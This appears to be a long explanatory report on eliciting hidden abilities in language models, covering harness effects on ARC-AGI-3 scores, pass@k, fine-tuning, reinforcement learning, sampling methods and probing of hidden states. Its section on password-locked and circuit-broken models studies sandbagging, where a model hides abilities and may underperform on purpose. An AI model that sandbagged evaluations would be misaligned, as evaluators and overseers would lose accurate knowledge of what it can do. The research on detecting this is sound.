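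ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need far more exploration than people, so action efficiency would still distinguish the two. It now reports that this holds for brute-force methods, but that the strongest models show a more all-or-nothing pattern, playing a game about as efficiently as people once they understand how it works.

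The foundation still declined to call the result AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in November 2026, but does not state which harness produced those scores.

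### Which part of the harness made the difference

OpenAI changed two settings at once, and the Provider Adapter combines them too, so neither comparison shows what each contributes. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, changed the parts separately for a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the public games:

| Treatment of old turns | Invitation to take notes | Reasoning kept | Mean score |
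|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (Standard harness) | Yes | No | 9 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 72 |

Summarising the old turns instead of deleting them closed most of the gap, even without keeping any of the model's private reasoning. One sentence in the prompt, beginning "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply", invited the model to take notes. Removing it lowered the score by 27 points, and keeping the reasoning more than made up for the loss. A single sentence with no information about the games can therefore affect the score as much as a major piece of engineering. Notes and retained reasoning seem to serve partly the same purpose.

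The exact shares are uncertain because Lencevicius chose games where the gap between the harnesses was already large, and counted one run for each combination of game and set-up. On one game, the same Standard set-up scored 58 in one run and 18 in a later one. For another combination, the sentence about notes raises the score by either 27 points or 13, depending on which of two runs is counted.

Time and token limits also cut some runs short. Without its earlier reasoning, the model took much longer over each action, and two of the four Standard runs ended at the benchmark's 12-hour limit. To check whether the time limit explained the gap in scores, Lencevicius scored only the first 150 actions of every run, but this narrowed the gap only from 63 points to 54. Some other runs stopped because the model spent its whole allowance of 8,192 tokens thinking about a summary and then returned an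 empty one. From the scores alone, these runs would look like lost games.

Deleting old material does not always hurt performance. Lencevicius also built short artificial tasks in which a model needs a fact that it saw much earlier. After the harness deleted the fact, a small OpenAI model succeeded in all 200 trials if it could look the fact up again, but in 15 of 200 if it could not, about as often as by guessing. A small Anthropic model also succeeded in all 200 trials if it could look the fact up, but in none if it could not, because it gave no answer. In ARC-AGI-3, players work out the rules of a game as they play and cannot look them up, which suggests why performance there is so sensitive to memory.

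Tools can raise scores further. NVIDIA built a harness that gives agents a persistent memory and has them write a working model of each game in code, and *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The same model has scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 85.1% on the same 25 games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) separates the effects of memory and tools by letting an automatic process revise the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 when only the harness's memory could change, and 77.5 when its skills and tools could change too. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, improvements to memory added 4.8 points, and improvements to skills and tools added another 12.3.

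These results are less clear evidence of hidden ability than those from the two general settings, because people building a harness for the public games can learn from those games what helps. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness with code execution, where Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize regards such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter.

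### Which score measures the model

Both the 62.7% and the 99.9% are scores for a model plus software. TNW took roughly the view that only the first is the model's score, arguing that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system while the product on sale is a model. But the Standard harness also has a memory policy, which is to discard the private reasoning and, when space runs out, the oldest turns. Every score depends on some such policy, because a model with fixed weights retains nothing from one call to the next.

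The working definition of a latent ability is based on the best score within a declared budget, and the Provider Adapter is a very modest intervention. It uses settings that are available to any OpenAI customer and contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made a similar distinction in reply to OpenAI's July result. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepted general settings that were not developed for it.

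GPT-5.6 Sol serves as an approximate control. With the same two settings it reached only 38.3%, although on the public games instead of the semi-private ones. The settings alone do not produce a high score, so Astra's much higher score must come mostly from Astra itself. The Provider Adapter also matches the human test more closely, because the testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

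The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model does when it must decide for itself what to write down, and because it tests models from different companies through the same interface. But that interface is not entirely neutral. OpenAI says its models learn in training to rely on retained reasoning, so discarding that reasoning handicaps them more than models that rely on it less. Chollet conceded that letting each company use its own settings makes the comparison less equal, but thought this was acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

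Either of Astra's scores is defensible, but a fair comparison between models needs scores from the same harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, with a footnote about Astra's harness. Both older models were tested on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus was tested at only one effort setting because the testing window was short, so it might have scored higher at another.

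Much of Astra's apparent weakness in learning new games was a removable handicap, and this conclusion is about as secure as conclusions of this kind can be. The large difference between Astra and Sol under similar settings came with a change of model, so varying the test conditions alone cannot show how much of that difference Sol could have closed with further help.

### More attempts

The last thing to change is the number of tries. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

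pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87, of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. This can reflect a real ability that a single attempt would almost always miss. But guessing can also produce a high pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Someone who picks at random among four options has a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94, of being right at least once in only 10 attempts.

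Before crediting a model with a rare success, the judge should work out how often guessing would have succeeded over the same number of attempts. ARC-AGI-3's designers did this in advance. They accepted a level only if a player pressing keys at random would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the opening level. At that threshold, 100 random tries would produce at least one success about 1% of the time, so a model's success within 100 attempts would be evidence of ability. Over 10,000 tries the chance rises to about 63%, so a single success would be weak evidence.

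Tower of Hanoi is a good case for extra attempts because a model is very unlikely to guess the 255 correct moves that eight disks require. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the Apple study, collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable next token, but solved the puzzle 18.2% of the time when it chose with some randomness, as models usually do. By the formula, 10 such attempts would contain a correct solution about 87% of the time, and a simulator could pick it out. The model's problem at eight disks was unreliability, but more attempts would not have got it much further, since it collapsed at nine disks even with some randomness.

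A model that fails every attempt in a small sample may still be able to solve the problem. The Apple group analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. If all 25 are wrong, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. Given 100 attempts and a checker to identify correct answers, a model with that success rate would almost certainly solve the puzzle.

The formula assumes that p is the same on every attempt, which is reasonable for one problem but not for a whole benchmark. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. The actual figure is much lower, so Sol's failures must have clustered on tasks that it almost never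 solves. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it solved nearly all the tasks it had failed at first. Most of Astra's failures on this benchmark therefore look like unreliability, while most of Sol's look like missing ability, at least at four attempts and with that harness.

A rare success is useful only if someone can recognise it. Software tests, proof checkers and puzzle simulators can identify right answers with little effort. Without any check, a user with 100 answers, two of them right, is no better off than with one answer, because a random pick is right 2% of the time. An imperfect check can still accept more wrong answers than right ones. For example, a check that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones would pass the two right answers and about five wrong ones, so fewer than a third of the accepted answers would be correct.

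## Testing with a small amount of further training

When better prompts, a better harness and more attempts have all failed, the next step is to change the model itself by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. The training program measures the probability the model assigns to a good answer, calculates how to change each weight to make that answer more probable, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction.

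This makes fine-tuning a stronger test than prompting. A prompt works only if somebody thinks of the right words, whereas training searches for the ability automatically, and nobody has to know why the model was failing. But a prompt leaves the weights as they were, while training can add something that was not there before. Four facts help a judge to tell whether the training revealed the ability or taught it:

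- The number of examples: one solved problem cannot contain a course in algebra, but 50,000 solved problems can.
- Their content: ten examples that give away a trick may teach a narrow task, while an example with a wrong answer can hardly teach right ones.
- Transfer: if training on geometry problems also brings out number theory, the number theory did not come from the examples.
- The control: whether a model that lacks the ability gains as much from the same training.

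### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody can check the judge's verdict on an ordinary model, because nobody knows beforehand what the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by training models to hide abilities. The models learned to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. To anyone without the password, the locked model looks incompetent. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password, and compared its new score with the score it got with the password.

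The locked models had about seven billion weights, and most of the weak models they imitated had one billion. The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU.

When answers were long texts, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. The number of examples a judge is allowed should therefore depend on the form of the answers. A judge limited to 50 would probably have been right about the hidden coding ability but could have concluded that the hidden exam knowledge was missing.

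The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own score with the password, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Even training on the weak model's answers raised the score slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers could not have taught the locked model to do better than the weak one, so the training must have loosened the lock.

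Training also recovered abilities that the examples did not cover. When one model was locked on both code and mathematics, training on examples from one usually unlocked the other, and this mostly held even when each subject had its own password. Transfer between subjects was less consistent on MMLU. Examples from a subject that had never been locked did little, so a judge should use examples from tasks the model is failing.

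Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model gets no demonstrations and is only graded on its own answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, as long as the weak behaviour was good enough to produce some correct answers. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, and failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens.

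A lock that researchers add to a finished model may be unusually easy to undo. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million weights from scratch on sequences of simple number operations, with the lock in place from the start. Further training still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many examples as it did for models that were locked afterwards.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) strengthened password locks with circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its output, to be different when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still brought out the hidden ability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the internal activity, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models.

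*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds of lock to develop a method that needs neither the password nor any training. The method starts with a prefill, in which the researchers write the first words of the model's answer. The prefill alone recovers part of the hidden ability, and the researchers use the changes it causes inside the network to look for the components responsible for the poor performance.

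These experiments particularly interest evaluators because a capable model might one day underperform on purpose. For the dispute about unhobbling, they are useful mainly because they show how often a test finds an ability that is known to be there. The counts are probably optimistic, though, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to perform well on these same tasks before locking them. That may have made the ability easier to recover than a naturally hidden one would be.

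### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The reinforcement learning that turns language models into reasoning models is the best-known case of training after pretraining. If it mostly brings out abilities the models gained in pretraining, the rise of reasoning models was a large unhobbling, much as Aschenbrenner described it. If it instead teaches new abilities, the progress of reasoning models is a poor guide to what remains hidden in current models.

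The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a popular version called GRPO, training then compares the answers within the group. With rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, a group average of r̄ and a standard deviation of σ, answer i gets the weight

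Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive weight more probable and answers with a negative weight less probable. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Since the method only chooses among answers that the model already produces, there is an obvious suspicion that it adds nothing new.

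In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. They also tested coding and visual reasoning.

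With one attempt per problem, the trained models clearly outscored the base models, in two cases by nearly 30 points. But the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Nearly every AIME problem that a trained model could solve, its base model could solve too. In one training run, the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score over 256 attempts fell.

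Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

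Lucky guesses may account for some of the base model's success at the bottom of the table. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. The base model also gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model, so it had more chances to guess correctly.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's rare successes were lucky guesses by reading its reasoning. On school word problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, it had reached the answer by at least one valid argument in 24 cases out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, it had done so in 5 out of 6. The base models also caught up on coding, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes every test is almost never a lucky guess.

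The same study also shows that the test can detect new ability. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by distillation, on long solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. The catching up that the base model showed after reinforcement learning therefore does not happen after every kind of training.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

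Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that earlier runs had been too short and had used too narrow a range of problems. After longer training on more varied tasks, their model stayed ahead of its base model over a wide range of allowed attempts, and it solved some tasks that the base model had failed every time. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model could overtake its base model with more training.

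*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning tends to get stuck. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is 0, so the average is 0 and, by the formula above, so is every weight Aᵢ. The problem then has no effect on training. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time, so it learns almost nothing from problems at the edge of its ability.

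As a remedy, they gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem, then chose 10 problems that it solved only after many attempts and 10 that it came close to solving but never did. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the weaker model trained on them before going through ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times with five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. On average, the score over 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above that of the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

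Cai and colleagues describe this as moving the boundary of what the models can do. But solutions to 20 problems per round are too few to cover the mathematics in the test problems, so they may instead have shown the models how to use knowledge they already had. Running the same cycle on a model with much weaker mathematics would help separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, failing in 256 attempts did not mean the ability was far out of reach.

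Researchers can also look at which words the training changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side. Wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else they let the base model write. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the one-attempt score rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did in this set-up, raised its score to 13.2%.

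The base model therefore had most of what it needed for these solutions, but nobody found a simple rule to replace the missing 4%. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own most probable token at the same places, after the same opening, it scored only 14.7%. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at likely moments for a check, as the trained model often did, lowered the score to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning had supplied the judgement about where to stop and check and what to write next, which looks more like a small amount of teaching than the removal of an obstacle.

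All these models are small by the standards of 2026. The results do not settle how much of the strongest commercial models' ability came from reinforcement learning, since developers train those models for much longer and on a far wider range of tasks.

### Better sampling from the base model

If reinforcement learning only makes good answers more frequent, a better way of choosing answers might do the same without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this idea with a method called power sampling. A language model assigns a probability p to every possible complete answer. Power sampling aims to choose answers in proportion to p⁴ instead of p, which favours answers that already have a high probability.

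Low temperature, a common setting, does something similar one token at a time. Suppose a model has only three possible answers, one that begins with A and has probability 0.4, and two that begin with B and have probability 0.3 each. Low temperature raises the first token's probability to the fourth power, so A gets a weight of 0.4⁴ and B gets 0.6⁴, and the model begins with B about 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so the A answer gets a weight of 0.4⁴ and the two B answers together get twice 0.3⁴, and the model chooses the A answer about 61% of the time.

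Nobody can list all the possible answers of a real model, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and usually keeps the version that the base model finds more probable. For an average answer, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as normal. These are the one-attempt scores of two of their three models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions:

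| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

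On MATH500, power sampling gave the Qwen model 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and low temperature, which needs no extra computation, gave it 67%. The Phi model is a less useful comparison because reinforcement learning barely improved its mathematics and damaged its coding, so even a small gain from power sampling would exceed the gain from training.

Later results are mixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a version of power sampling that is 7 to 40 times as fast as the earlier kind and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But when Zhang and colleagues tried Karan and Du's method on three newer pairs of models, it recovered only 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. Their base models already ran at a fairly low temperature, which left less to gain.

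Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 20.0% when it chose the most probable token each time. Long answers may be part of the reason, because power sampling nearly doubled the share of answers that ended without a result. Preferring probable answers seems to help with problems the model often gets right anyway, but harder problems still need training.

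### Training on a single example

If training mainly brings out abilities a model already has, very few examples should be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost exactly the same results.

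Another of their examples shows how little the content of a training example can matter. It asks for the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before this training, the model already gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. The answer key had 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer, but the MATH500 score still reached 74.0%.

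Training on the geometry problem alone also raised the model's score on algebra problems from 37.1% to 89.5%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology. By the tests of number, content and transfer, this looks like a clear case of a hidden ability.

But the low starting score makes the model's hidden ability look larger than it was. Wang and colleagues found that much of the improvement from some examples came from fixing the format. Before this training, their model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave an answer. They also trained the model with an answer key that no attempt could match, so it never received a reward for being right. Its score on MATH500 still rose to 64.4%, and it reached 63.4% when they trained it using only a term that encourages varied output.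 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which needs no further training, before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. Training on one example raised the MATH500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, from 40.8% to only 45.8%, though training on the 1,209 examples raised it to no more than 43.2%. Training on a single example can also take a lot of computation. The model attempted the example 1,024 times in every training step, or about two million times over nearly 2,000 steps, so a judge who limits computing power as well as examples might not count this as a small intervention.

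### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that did not depend on whether its answers were right. The model's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but GRPO is biased towards what the model already does. To keep training stable, it is designed to limit how far a token's probability can move at once, typically to 20% in either direction. With random rewards, most of the pushes up and down cancel out. But if a probability has moved past the limit, GRPO on average pushes it back. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall by more than 20% but cannot rise by that much, because its probability would exceed 1. It therefore gets only upward corrections, which make the model more likely to produce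 the tokens it already strongly favours.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to such habits. One of them was reasoning by writing code without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training on such rewards raised the share of answers that used this method from about 65% to over 90%, and the method is associated with higher scores on these models.

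Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to memorization as another explanation. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. From this partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly, so it had almost certainly seen the MATH500 problems during pretraining.

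Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long chains of fractions and squares, that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, even beyond the best of its 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. So on MATH500, random rewards had probably helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that this kind of training activates stored answers.

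This weakens other results besides the random-reward one. Karan and Du used the same model and the same benchmark, and a method that favours probable answers will also favour memorised ones. Wang and colleagues relied on a smaller model from the same family. Training can reveal a memorised answer hidden in the weights, but a forecaster who wants to know whether a model can reason should not count it. Testing on problems written after the model was trained is a simple way to guard against this.

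Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing accounts: the biased training rule, contaminated tests, and the idea that a strong enough model gains from almost any training. Some researchers have found gains from random rewards in other families of models. The experiments use different prompts, models and training settings, so their results are hard to compare.

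*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test for dormant ability. The researchers told a version of OLMo-2, an open model, to solve a mathematics problem, but replaced the problem with random tokens. They then rewarded its output by coin toss. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 training steps, and the same pattern appeared in a Qwen model and a Llama model. The outcome was very different when the researchers removed the instruction and left only the random tokens.

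The training supplied no problems, solutions or feedback about correctness, so it cannot have taught mathematics. This is about as close as anyone has come to training that only reveals what a model can already do. However, when rewards are random, some runs will do better than others by luck, which matters for any claim that the training helped "as much as" another method.

### When further training fails

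A failed run may mean that the training went wrong. The quickest check is whether the model has learned to reproduce the examples it trained on. In the password experiments, the models still had their full ability to explain mistakes in programs, but fine-tuning never fully restored it, probably because they could not closely imitate the explanations they trained on.

Poor demonstrations can have the same effect, as the ones from Llama 7B did. This is a serious problem when a model's hidden ability might exceed that of the people who write its examples, because a low score after training may then reflect the quality of the demonstrations rather than what the model can do.

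Failed reinforcement learning is weaker evidence still, unless the model sometimes succeeded during training. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and training gives it eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems. It will solve only about eight problems, and it will learn nothing from the rest. The judge should report how many training problems had at least one correct answer. If hardly any did, training on a few worked solutions is a better next step than more reinforcement learning.

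The most informative check on the planned training is to take a similar model that does have the ability, lock the ability behind a password, and see whether the training unlocks it. The more of these locked models the training unlocks, the more its failure on the real model suggests that the ability is missing. Natural hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than locked ones, so a cautious forecaster will assume that the training finds fewer of them.

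The judge can call the ability missing with that amount of training if the procedure passes that check, the demonstrations are good, and the model has learned its training examples but its score on new problems hasn't improved. The ability may still appear after much more training, but the forecaster should expect developers to need data that demonstrate it, and should estimate how long collecting those data will take.

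## Signs available before any intervention works

A forecaster may have to make a judgment while every prompt, harness and training run is still failing. The evidence is then indirect, and can come from a model's internal activity, proofs about what its architecture can compute, or wrong answers that are getting closer to correct. Such evidence cannot establish a latent ability as defined earlier, because that requires a cheap intervention that works, but it can change how likely one seems.

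### Reading information out of a model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list a hidden state, and they look for information in it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that they train separately from the model. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a page of bookkeeping contains an error:

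1. They collect several thousand pages and label each one "error" or "no error".
2. They run the model on each page and save the hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token, which can draw on the whole page.
3. They train the probe on most of the saved states. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
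4. They test the probe on the remaining pages.

If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1.5, which gives an 82% probability of an error.

The model's own weights stay the same throughout. If the probe spots 90% of the errors on pages that the model passes as correct, the model may contain the information but not use it in its answer. Alternatively, the probe may have learned to find errors by itself. It is trained on several thousand labelled pages, far more than the 50 examples in the earlier bookkeeping test, and hidden states preserve much of the original text.

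### Checking what the probe has learned

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. The tags had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

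selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the larger network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence that ELMo had learned the grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

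Low selectivity does not show that the information is absent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe used the relevant structure or something else. Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that a high control score need not come from the probe alone, because the model's own representations may also help with the random task.

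A judge who uses a probe should therefore report its score alongside both a control score and the score of a classifier that sees only the text. The comparison with the text-only classifier matters a great deal in a recent result.

### Information that a model holds but does not state

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to find out whether models register what a user's request requires. They sorted requests by three properties: whether the answer needs information from outside, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, reading the hidden state before the model had written anything. They also asked each model to classify the same requests in words, after an explanation of the categories and four examples. These are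 the shares of requests with all three properties right:

| Model | Probe | Model's own classification | Classifier that sees only words and word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% | 83.3% |

The probes beat the models' own classifications by 25 to 38 percentage points. For Llama, the probe was right and the model's stated classification wrong on 29.6% of requests, while the reverse was true on 3.6%. Choo and colleagues call this pattern "structured but silent".

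The last column weakens the case for hidden knowledge. A crude classifier with no access to any language model also beat all four models, so more than half of Llama's gap could come from having 1,600 labelled examples rather than four. Some categories follow conventions that a newcomer would have to learn. For instance, a request to find a hotel counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one.

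Better evidence comes from 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a "Current Stock" report that already contains the figure the user wants. The probes got 58–62% of these fully right, while the text-only classifiers got 36–39%. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about the request beyond its vocabulary. But a model could recognise that a task needs a web search without being able to search well, and Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

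To test whether a model uses what its hidden states contain, researchers have to change the states and watch the output. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They saved each model's hidden states as it solved a question step by step. They then asked the same question with an instruction to give only the answer, and swapped one of the saved states into that run. On average, 17% of LLaMA's saved states and 28% of Qwen's led to the right answer, including some from attempts that had ended in a wrong answer. On questions it had not seen, a linear probe could tell the states that led to the right answer from those that didn't.

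For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas then calculated a direction that pointed towards the average helpful state and away from the average unhelpful one. They turned the hidden state of the answer-only run to point that way. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. LLaMA had reached 69% by reasoning step by step, which took about ten times as many tokens.

Building each direction requires the correct answer, which weakens this result as evidence of hidden ability. LLaMA wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning per question, so sorting the states is like allowing 200 attempts and keeping the ones that match the answer key. Most of the tasks offer only a few possible answers, so some attempts will match by luck. Turning the state towards the average unhelpful one instead cut LLaMA's accuracy to 9%, far worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. That suggests the directions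 partly encode the answer.

A single direction for a whole task, which anyone could apply to a new question, did not help. LLaMA stayed at 46% and Qwen slipped to 50%. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict each question's direction from its prompt, without success. The per-question directions give the model too much information about the task to count.

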